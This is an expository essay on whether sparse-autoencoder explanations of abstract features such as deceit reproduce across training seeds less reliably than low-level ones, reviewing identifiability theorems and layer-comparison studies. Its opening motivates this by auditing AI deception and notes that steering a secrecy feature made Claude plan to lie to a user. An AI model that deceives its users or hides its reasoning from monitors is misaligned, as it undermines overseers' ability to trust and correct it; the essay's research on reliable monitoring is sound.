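# Whether explanations of abstract features in neural networks are less stable than explanations of low-level ones

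## What counts as a feature, an abstract feature and a stable explanation

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it as well as its output. In work on language models, the usual unit of explanation is the *feature*, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. Low-level features can concern only spelling, such as one in the language model GPT-2 that responds to the substring "Tor" at the start of words, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) list in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Abstract features concern meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, that respond to secrecy, to manipulation and to treacherous turns, where someone wins trust and then betrays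 it. A feature or explanation is *stable* to the extent that it reappears when a researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the random numbers from which training starts. It is an open question whether explanations of abstract features are less stable than explanations of low-level ones.

The stability of an explanation may matter much more for a deceit feature than for a "Tor" feature. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a recent Anthropic model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor who reads only the text may miss more of what goes on. Lindsey adds that investigations of misconduct by AI systems often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In February 2026, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 described experiments with features from sparse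 autoencoders, the main tool for finding features. Suppose an auditor finds a deceit feature, sees that it stays inactive through a conversation and concludes that the model was honest. That conclusion is worth very little if a second run of the same tool would have found a different deceit feature that was active throughout. Templeton and colleagues also caution that knowing about lies is different from lying, so even a perfectly reliable feature would not fully settle whether the model was honest.

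### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The activations carry a great deal of information about the text and the model's next output, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raw numbers are opaque to people.

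We can treat the *d* activations at one layer as a point *x* in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each coordinate, and the dot product of *x* with a direction of length one gives the distance of *x* along it. Much interpretability work relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a concept such as secrecy corresponds to a direction. Under this hypothesis, the further *x* lies along the direction, the more strongly the network represents secrecy, and adding more of the direction to *x* pushes the network's behaviour towards secrecy. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law, because researchers have also found features that occupy curved surfaces or several dimensions.

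Reading the individual coordinates, the neurons, is not enough because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions therefore cannot all be at right angles, and each neuron takes part in many of them. An interpreter then needs a way to work out the directions from the activations alone.

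### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network for this job. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is one *latent*, a candidate for a feature, and a latent "fires" on a token when its entry is above zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as well as it can:

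x′ = zD = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F.

The rows d₁ to d_F of the matrix D are directions in activation space, each of length one, and together they form the *dictionary*. Its size F is the number of latents, usually far larger than *d*. (Many versions also add a constant offset to x′.) Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F),

averaged over a large body of text. The squared distance is the rebuilding error. The sum of the latents is a charge for activity, and λ sets the rate of exchange between the two. The fixed length of the directions closes a loophole, since otherwise training could escape the charge by making every z small and every d long. The upshot is that few latents fire on any one token: on average fewer than 300, even in the dictionary of about 34 million that Templeton and colleagues trained.

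A popular variant, *TopK*, replaces the sparsity penalty with a hard limit. It keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so there is no λ to tune. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly use k = 64 with a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

Neither recipe refers to meaning. Training favours directions that rebuild the activations using few active latents, and people interpret the latents as concepts afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trace much of the hope for the method to the presupposition that a network has a "unique, objective decomposition" into features and that a sparse autoencoder can uncover it. Under certain mathematical conditions, only one decomposition is possible. In practice, the loss has many local optima (dictionaries that no small adjustment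 improves), and the one training reaches depends on its initial random weights. A number called the *seed* fixes these weights.

To see whether two seeds led to the same latent, one cannot compare latent 5 with latent 5. The order is arbitrary: shuffle the latents and the autoencoder computes exactly what it did before. Researchers therefore pair each latent with a close counterpart in the other dictionary, usually by *cosine similarity*,

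cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they lie at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Both Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues set the bar for a match at 0.7. That is an angle of about 45 degrees, so "the same feature" is a looser notion than it sounds, although two random directions in a space of many hundred dimensions would come nowhere near it.

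### Four stand-ins for "abstract"

An abstract feature, in the sense that matters for deceit, is defined by its meaning or role and shared by many surface forms. Researchers can't measure abstractness directly, so studies use four proxies that can be counted or scored.

The oldest criterion for abstractness is the depth of the layer. In image networks, early layers respond to edges and later ones to more complex patterns, and Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. But a single layer can contain both concrete and abstract features. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) examines layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, and shows one latent that detects the name "Robert" and another that marks uncertainty. Abstraction also does not simply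 keep rising with depth. Late layers have to settle on a next token, and a latent there may represent little beyond that token. Lin and colleagues give the example of a latent that makes a model backtrack in its reasoning when a researcher increases its activation. The latent might represent uncertainty, or it might only raise the probability of the token "Wait".

Another stand-in, the variety of tokens that trigger a feature, has the merit of applying to single latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compute the entropy

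H = −Σ π(v) ln π(v),

where π(v) is the share of a latent's firings that fall on token v. A latent that fires on one token only scores 0, and one that fires equally often on a thousand tokens scores about 6.9. This ought to separate "Tor" from secrecy. It copes less well with two other latents on their list. The one for words starting with "L" can fire on an enormous range of tokens, all of them united by spelling. The one for the phrase "no longer" has a definite meaning and hardly any variety.

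Some studies judge how abstract a feature is by its place in a parent-child hierarchy. A parent feature, such as "food", is general, and a child, such as "potatoes", is active only when the parent is. Here too, a more general feature can be less closely tied to meaning. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, the parent is "starts with the letter L" and the child is the token "lion", so the feature about spelling counts as the more abstract one. Barez and colleagues describe a latent in a small dictionary that fires on "bank" in both the financial and the geographical sense. In a larger dictionary, it splits into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks, and both are more closely tied to meaning than the parent.

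The remaining option is human judgement of the concept, often with a language model in place of the human. Templeton and colleagues call their features abstract because many of them respond to the same concept in several languages, in pictures as well as text, and in concrete instances as well as general discussion. Their latent for insecure code also fires on images of people bypassing security measures. This is fairly rich evidence, but more often the judge has only a short written description. Two latents can both have a description about "beauty" even though, in an example from Lin and colleagues, one fires on the word itself and the other on a scene that only a longer stretch of text reveals as beautiful. Lin and colleagues address this by measuring how widely the influence on a latent spreads over the preceding text. The influence comes from a single token for the "Robert" latent and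 from many tokens for the uncertainty latent.

A finding that features in deep layers are unstable need not contradict a finding that high-entropy latents are stable, because one study sorts features by layer depth and the other by entropy.

### What can change, and what can stay the same

Instability can come from the network or from the tool used to interpret it. Retraining the network from a new seed produces new weights and perhaps new features. A researcher may instead keep the network fixed and train a new dictionary on it, with a different seed, size or text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the field's tools are themselves trained, including sparse autoencoders, probes (simple classifiers that detect a labelled property from activations) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to the activations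 to change behaviour). Neurons are part of the network, so they need no separate training.

When two dictionaries are trained on the same fixed network, the computation is the same, so any disagreement between them comes from how the tool decomposes it. Paulo and Belrose also train both of their autoencoders on the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differ. Retrained networks are harder to compare because they have no common coordinate system. A direction that represents secrecy in one network is meaningless in the other, so researchers have to compare how the two networks respond to the same inputs.

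"Explanation" is also an elastic word, and at least five things might return or fail to return. The most exacting test asks for the same *direction*. Directions can change, however, while the *subspace* they span stays put. Take the four axes of a four-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, and compare them with

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no direction has a match at a threshold of 0.7, yet the two sets span the same subspace. This agreement is informative only when the subspace has far fewer dimensions than the activation space, because any *d* independent directions span the whole of a *d*-dimensional space.

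The *set of inputs on which a feature fires* can also stay the same when D changes, since W and b determine when a latent fires and D determines only what it contributes to the reconstruction. Comparing firing sets also works between networks that don't share coordinates.

An explanation can also be a *written description*, which researchers usually obtain by giving a language model the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and asking it to describe the pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use latents. They train one language model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. Either way, putting an explanation into words adds some imprecision. Two descriptions may agree even though the latents behind them differ, as with "beauty", and two describers may word the same latent differently.

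Finally, there is the *effect on behaviour*, which researchers test by *steering*, or changing the activations along a direction and watching the output. When Templeton and colleagues set their secrecy latent to five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its private scratchpad to lie to the user. But a reproducible effect does not guarantee a reproducible direction. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request need not be the only one that does so.

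### A strong claim and a weak claim

The claim that explanations of abstract features are unstable has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that they are unstable by nature, because the network has no single feature for a concept such as deceit, so even a better tool could not find one. The weak version is that current tools recover abstract features less reliably than low-level ones, for whatever reason.

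Testing the weak claim requires comparing abstract and low-level latents that come from the same layer and dictionary and fire about equally often. Frequency matters because deceit is much rarer in ordinary text than commas are, and a rare feature, however concrete, provides fewer examples to learn from in training. The weak claim gains support if the abstract latents reappear less often across training runs, and loses support otherwise. Evidence that latents are unstable overall doesn't support either side. Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds shared only 30 percent of the latents in one large dictionary, but this doesn't show whether the missing latents were mostly abstract or low-level.

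The way a feature is measured can also affect how stable it appears. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, a researcher can check the tokens and calculate how reliably the script is present when the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues found that this technique does not work for more abstract features, so they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a description fitted the text on a scale from 0 to 3. If the measurement is less precise for abstract features, some of their apparent instability will come from the measurement.

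The strong claim needs much more support. A proof that activations leave abstract features undetermined in a way that they do not leave low-level ones would establish it. A failure that persisted across very different tools and all five kinds of stability would more or less establish it too. A flaw peculiar to sparse autoencoders would not be enough. One such flaw is *feature absorption*, in which the "starts with L" latent fails to fire on the word "lion" because the "lion" latent already encodes the first letter and training favors one active latent over two. Showing that two separately trained networks represent deceit differently would not be enough either. Each network might still have one definite deceit feature that a good tool would find every time, and the explanation would only fail to transfer between networks. A single method that recovered abstract features as dependably as low-level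 ones would refute the strong claim, at least for the networks and concepts on which it worked.

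## What theory says about when a description is unique

Consider two features whose strengths, z₁ and z₂, vary independently across a body of text, each following a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). If their directions are a₁ and a₂, the activations are x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂. Now mix the strengths:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², and this mixing leaves that sum unchanged, so u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussians too. In effect we have rotated the two factors. We can write the activations just as well in terms of the new pair:

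x = u₁(a₁ + a₂)/√2 + u₂(a₁ − a₂)/√2.

Suppose a₁ stands for secrecy and a₂ for formality. One interpreter reports the features as secrecy and formality, and another reports them as "secret and formal" and "secret rather than formal". Both descriptions reconstruct every activation exactly. Testing on more text can't distinguish them, because they imply the same distribution of activations. The strong claim holds only if an ambiguity of this kind affects abstract features but not low-level ones.

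### An impossibility theorem and its loophole

Descriptions can also fail to be unique when the factors are not Gaussian. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies methods that try to separate the factors behind a set of images, such as an object's position and colour, without labels. It proves that if z is a vector of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions g for which g(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of g(z) depends on every component of z. One way to build such a g is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the resulting vector, and undo the stretching.

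For any process that turns z into images, there is a second process that starts from g(z), undoes g, and then runs the first process. Both produce the same images equally often, so a method given only the images can't determine which process made them. If its output separates the factors of one process, it thoroughly mixes those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not help.

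The theorem covers arbitrary data, so avoiding its conclusion requires labels, hints that serve the same purpose, or assumptions. Locatello and colleagues argue that we need assumptions about both the method and the data. An assumption built into the method makes it settle on one answer, and the data must satisfy a matching assumption for that answer to be the true one. If the data don't, the method could return the same features from every seed and be wrong every time. In practice, the methods they tested did not settle on one answer. They trained more than 12,000 models across six methods and seven data sets, with 50 seeds for each setting, and found that the seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

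Linearity is the assumption that matters most for sparse autoencoders. When the factors are not Gaussian, the stretching makes g a curved function, which is ruled out if a method requires activations to be a weighted sum of the factors. A plain rotation is still allowed, but it can now be detected because it makes the factors dependent. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, so u₂ must be small when u₁ is large. Locatello and colleagues recount that this is how linear independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, recovers its sources uniquely. The nonlinear version has no such guarantee in general.

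### When sparsity fixes the directions

Sparse autoencoders look for more features than the space has dimensions, so linearity alone isn't enough to make a description unique, and they also rely on sparsity. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), much earlier work on uniqueness assumes that a particular sparse process generated the data, then derives conditions for recovering the true dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two reasons why such results may not apply to trained autoencoders. We know little about whether the dictionaries they learn meet the conditions, and their encoder, a single matrix followed by a simple cut-off, is probably too weak to compute the sparse codes that the theory is about.

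Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove uniqueness results that bear directly on dictionaries for language models. In their notation x is the input text and f(x) is its vector of activations, and they postulate that

f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

The columns a₁ to a_M of the matrix A are the directions of M true features, called atoms, and z(x) lists the strength of each atom on the text. No strength is negative, and z is *K-sparse*, meaning that at most K strengths are above zero on any one text.

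The directions also have to be well separated. For some fixed γ > 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

must hold for every list of coefficients v with at most 2K non-zero entries. In words, no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. The number 2K appears because two rival accounts of the same activations, each using at most K atoms, differ by a combination of at most 2K atoms. That combination adds up to zero, so by the inequality all its coefficients are zero and the two accounts are the same. Once we know A, then, each activation vector has only one sparse description.

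Peng and colleagues assume that the data are *K-rich* to show that A itself is unique. For every set of K atoms, there must be texts on which only those atoms are active, and the atoms' strengths must vary so much that no finite list of linear relations covers all the cases. If K is 2, every pair of atoms must occur together, and the ratio of their strengths must take infinitely many values. This is an idealisation, because no finite collection of texts satisfies it.

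Under these conditions, suppose that a rival dictionary has m directions, also well separated, and rebuilds every activation exactly with at most k of them active at once. Theorem 1 says that the rival is identical to A and z, apart from the order of its features, if any of the following holds:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K.

So no exact dictionary can use fewer active features than the true one, and an exact dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice as many active features as the true one.

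The argument is easiest to follow when the rival has the same size and sparsity and K is 2. The atoms a₁ and a₂ span a plane, and by richness the activations spread across it. The rival rebuilds these activations from pairs of its own directions, and it has only finitely many pairs. A pair that spans a different plane overlaps this one in at most a line, and finitely many lines can't cover the activations, so one of the rival's pairs must span the same plane. The same is true for every pair of atoms. The plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₁ and a₃ along the line of a₁. The rival has both planes, so it must have the direction where they cross. If a₁ appeared only with a₂, there would be no second plane to cross the first, and many other pairs of directions would work equally well.

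Peng and colleagues also give an everyday example. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree standing alone, they would then need to say both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". This vocabulary has as many words as "tree" and "sidewalk", but it makes the description longer.

### Common atoms come first

A real autoencoder has too few latents, rebuilds the activations only roughly and learns from one particular body of text. Theorem 2 covers this case. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of atom i, which is the share of texts on which it is active, and rank the atoms from the most to the least prevalent. The *tail mass* T(m) is the total prevalence of all atoms after the m-th. Peng and colleagues take a dictionary of size m whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible and show that it recovers every atom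 with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

Here, aᵢ counts as recovered if some learned direction has a cosine similarity with it above a chosen level and that direction's latent fires on nearly the same texts. The constant C depends on this level and on K, but not on m or M.

The tail mass is the average number of active atoms that a dictionary leaves out when its m latents represent the m most common atoms. A near-optimal dictionary can't have an error much larger than this. Getting a common atom wrong would produce a larger error, so such a dictionary represents the common atoms correctly.

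This theorem replaces richness with conditions on the training text. Exactly K atoms must be active on each text, and their strengths must spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without bunching. Whenever one atom is active, each other atom must have at least some fixed probability of being absent, because no method could tell apart two atoms that always appear together. The dictionary must also use the right K, which nobody knows for a real model.

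If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes rank² ≤ m/C. Even if C were as small as 1, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would be guaranteed to recover only the 128 most common atoms. Guaranteeing recovery of the 10,000th would require 100 million latents, about three times as many as Templeton and colleagues trained. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and in their simulations dictionaries recovered far more than the theorem guarantees. They also checked their theoretical results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the doubt is whether language models satisfy the postulate.

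### A general feature and its special cases

Parent and child features break one of the conditions of Theorem 2, because the parent is never absent when the child is active. They also bring back some of the freedom that we saw with the Gaussians. Let the parent's direction be (1, 0) at strength 2 and the child's (0, 1) at strength 1. The activations are

2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1).

But they are also

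2.5·(1, 0) + 1·(−0.5, 1) = (2, 1).

The second description has moved half a unit of the parent's direction out of the child and made up for it by raising the parent's strength. In general, for any mixing factor λ ≥ 0,

zₚaₚ + z_c a_c = (zₚ + λz_c)aₚ + z_c(a_c − λaₚ),

where p stands for the parent and c for the child. The child's strength is the same on both sides. The parent's strength changes, but it is above zero on exactly the same texts as before, because the child never fires without the parent. Both features therefore fire on the same inputs under either description, and what is left open is the direction of the child and the strength of the parent.

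The cosine similarity between the two versions of the child is 1/√(1 + λ²). At λ = 0.5 it is 0.89, so a researcher would count them as the same feature. At λ = 1.1 it is 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the researcher would report that the child did not reappear, even though it fired on every text where it had fired before.

Whether training favours one description over the other depends on the loss. TopK counts only active latents, and both descriptions use two, so they tie. The older loss penalises the sum of the strengths. The original description has a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. The alternative has a penalty of about 3.62, because the child's direction must have length one and its strength rises to 1.12 to compensate. But moving the child's direction the other way, to lie along (2, 1), reduces the penalty to 2.24. The child then rebuilds the activations alone and the parent is inactive,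 which is called feature absorption. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent. The parent's strength would then have to be negative, which an autoencoder doesn't allow.

Theorem 3, proved under this assumption, concerns families of one parent and two children in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is, and each child gets a reasonable share of the cases. If such a family is common enough, a large enough dictionary has a separate latent for the parent and for each child, and each latent fires on almost exactly the texts where its feature is active. The theorem does not guarantee anything about directions.

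When a dictionary starts out too small, a general feature can disappear and then return as the dictionary grows, even though the network has not changed. For example, suppose every relevant text contains the atom "pet" and either "cat" or "dog". If the dictionary has one latent for these atoms, the best direction is a blend dominated by "pet", which fires on all the texts. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent, and the general feature returns.

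If we measure abstraction by place in a hierarchy, this theory gives little support to the claim that abstract features are less stable. A parent feature can disappear from a dictionary of the wrong size. But in a large enough dictionary, the more specific feature's direction can vary while the parent's stays the same.

### Concepts that lie on curves

All of these theorems treat a feature as a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) allow a concept to occupy a *manifold*, a curve or surface of few dimensions. The activations are then a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold, and a single-direction feature is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found the days of the week arranged around a circle, ages along a line and colours on a bowl-shaped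 surface. When they moved the activations gradually from one day's position to the next, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the network uses this geometry.

A dictionary can cover a circle with three directions 120 degrees apart, so that every point is a positive mixture of two neighbouring directions. Because a circle has no preferred directions, the same three rotated by 60 degrees cover it just as well. But each rotated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest original ones, so none counts as a match. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the instability between training runs arises this way, from "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same shape.

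Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a dictionary can represent a manifold. It *captures* the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains it and fires together for every point. It *tiles* the manifold if each latent responds to one region, such as a single day. *Dilution* is an intermediate case in which many redundant latents with overlapping regions jointly represent the manifold, and no small group is enough. Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary captures the manifold if its reconstruction is good, it contains a group of latents that spans the right subspace, and no two of its directions are too similar. For a circle, which needs two directions, the largest permitted similarity is one third. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder in place of the trained one.

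To see what happens in practice, they built synthetic data from 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each data point combined four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, the dictionary split each manifold across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, it diluted the manifolds.

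Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. These autoencoders diluted the manifolds, so that rebuilding one took many more latents than it had dimensions. On the manifold of years, for example, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others tracked the decade. The latents' directions agreed poorly across autoencoders, as did their activity on random text, but their activity on points from a given manifold agreed strongly.

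This is decent evidence that autoencoders can share a geometry without sharing features. It's weaker evidence about autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, because Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of autoencoder. They also didn't compare abstract concepts with low-level ones. Their manifolds include both sentence length and political bias, and they averaged the main result over all the manifolds.

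Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. They recovered geometric structure from only the strengths of twelve month-related latents on all 366 dates of the year, without using the latents' directions. Correlated atoms can apparently produce a manifold. But this doesn't settle the dispute about stability, because it doesn't show that those twelve latents are the only good way to divide up the year.

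### Why high-level variables might be the stable ones

A different line of theory leads us to expect that some high-level concepts are exactly the ones that different minds will share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different internal variables. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a big, complicated neural network. When can Alice be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses? ("Latent" here means any unobserved variable in a model of the world, rather than a unit of an autoencoder.)

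Her variable Λ must meet two conditions. *Mediation* requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once we know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. *Redundancy* requires that we can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent. An informal essay, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the general properties of dogs as another example, with individual dogs as the parts.

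The theorem is that, when both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable Λ is a natural latent. If Λ is redundant, X₁ and X₂ share the information about Λ. Everything they share goes through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain that information. Conversely, if Alice has her guarantee, it must hold whichever variable Bob uses. He could use X₁, because X₁ trivially accounts for what X₁ and X₂ have in common, so Λ must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

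The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only slightly violated. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a toss-up. Because the bias mediates between the batches, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

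Abstract features seem to benefit from redundancy, because different parts of a text often reveal the same one. We can usually tell from either half of a legal contract that it is formal, but we can't tell from the second half where a comma falls in the first. Deceit is a poor candidate for this, because a treacherous turn depends on the early part of the story looking like honest cooperation.

This result has limits when applied to dictionaries. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents don't always exist. When one does, the theorem implies only that Bob's variables contain the information. There may be no single direction that expresses it, and two autoencoders trained on Bob's network could still divide it up differently.

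### Would abstract features break the conditions?

These conditions concern how many features are active at once, how common each feature is, which ones occur together and how many dimensions they occupy, but not how abstract they are. Swapping the meanings of "deceit" and "comma" while keeping all the numbers the same would not change whether the theorems apply. To conclude from the theorems that abstract features are inherently unstable, one would need to show that abstract features violate the conditions and low-level features don't.

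Abstract features might be less stable because some of them are rare. Deceit, for example, is rare in ordinary text, and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for rare atoms. But most surnames and plant species are rare too, and some abstract features, such as one for questions, may be very common. Prevalence also depends on the training text, and a researcher can add more stories about liars. If that removed the instability, it wouldn't be inherent to abstract features.

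Dimension doesn't separate the two groups either. Certainty and political bias come in degrees and may well lie on curves, but so do colours and years. Features crowded into too few dimensions violate the separation condition whatever they mean. In a synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, features sharing a two-dimensional subspace mostly didn't reappear from one seed to the next. The richness condition is, if anything, harder for low-level features to meet. It requires every small group of atoms to occur together, and a text can easily be both secretive and formal, but a single token can't be both "lion" and "Tor". The opposite problem can arise with a feature for the language or tone of a text, which may be active almost everywhere, so that other features hardly ever occur without it.

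Abstract features seem most likely to break the co-occurrence condition, because many of them presuppose others. A text about deceit always involves someone who deceives. If the network has a feature for people or other agents, deceit is its child, and no additional text can completely separate the two. (Goals may have a further ambiguity, since different reward functions can account for the same behaviour.) Less abstract features can presuppose others too, as "lion" presupposes "starts with L". Under Theorem 3, the ambiguity from co-occurrence affects the direction of the deceit feature but barely changes which texts it fires on. An auditor who only checks whether the latent fires could accept this, but it is a bigger problem for someone who steers the model along the direction, because a direction like (−0.5, 1) adds deceit while removing some of whatever the parent represents.

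## Comparing whole layers of separately trained networks

Much of the evidence that abstract features are unstable comes from researchers who trained the same network several times and compared the copies layer by layer. These comparisons use depth as a proxy for abstraction, so if the copies agree in the early layers but not in the later ones, the abstract features seem to vary more. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, call the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree *representational alignment*. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results depend so much on the measure that we have to start with the measures themselves.

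### Five ways to score agreement

A researcher shows the same n inputs to both networks and records one layer of each. This gives two matrices, X for the first network and Y for the second, each with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Subtracting each column's mean simplifies the formulas. Since the two networks have no common coordinates, any measure must be insensitive to some differences between the matrices.

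*Permutation matching* pairs the units of one network with those of the other and correlates their responses, so it ignores only the order of the units. *Procrustes* analysis also ignores rotations and reflections, because it rotates or reflects X, without changing its shape, to bring it as close as possible to Y. *Linear regression* predicts each column of Y from a weighted sum of the columns of X, with no restriction on the weights, so it ignores stretching and shearing as well. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses all three. It treats permutation matching as a test of whether single neurons respond alike, Procrustes as a test of whether the geometry has the same shape, and regression as a test of whether the layers contain the same information.

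*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids matching units altogether. For every pair of inputs, it measures the distance between their activations within one network. It does the same in the other network and correlates the two lists of distances. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is similar but uses dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. Its linear version is

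CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation and overall scale but not stretching.

If a layer has two uncorrelated units that vary equally, and a second network has the same responses rotated by 45 degrees, then Procrustes, regression and CKA all give 1. Permutation matching gives only 0.71, because each new unit is an equal blend of the two old ones. If the second network instead has the same two units but one is three times as strong, regression still gives 1, while CKA drops to 0.78. Nine identical copies of a unit affect CKA exactly as one unit of triple strength does, so redundancy alone can lower the score. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, object to raw RSA and CKA because two networks with the same kinds of unit can look arbitrarily different if they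 have different numbers of copies.

The more forgiving measure can fail on wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure ignores every invertible linear transformation, it gives every pair of layers the same score once the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, because a linear map can then move the inputs anywhere. Kapoor and colleagues reduce this problem by cross-validation, fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others.

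### Ten networks that differ only in their seeds

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer image network, All-CNN-C, to sort small photographs into ten categories. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate, scoring between 84.4 and 85.9 percent. Mehrer and colleagues then showed each copy 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and applied RSA to the 499,500 pairs of images in every layer. They scored each pair of networks by the squared correlation between their distances, which is the share of variance the two sets of distances have in common, and averaged the scores over all 45 pairs of networks.

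The copies were very similar in the first layer, but the shared variance fell with depth and reached 44 percent in the last. Mehrer and colleagues saw about as large a drop between networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same categories. The decline was smaller in other architectures. Shared variance fell to 71 percent in a seven-layer network. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on a much larger set of images, it fell to 62 percent in one of the later layers but was back at 84 percent in the penultimate one.

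The 44 percent figure depends on how distance is measured. Mehrer and colleagues used correlation distance, which compares patterns of activity and disregards their overall strength. With Euclidean distance, the same ten networks share 74 percent of their variance at that layer. Agreement still declines with depth, but the networks appear more consistent by this measure.

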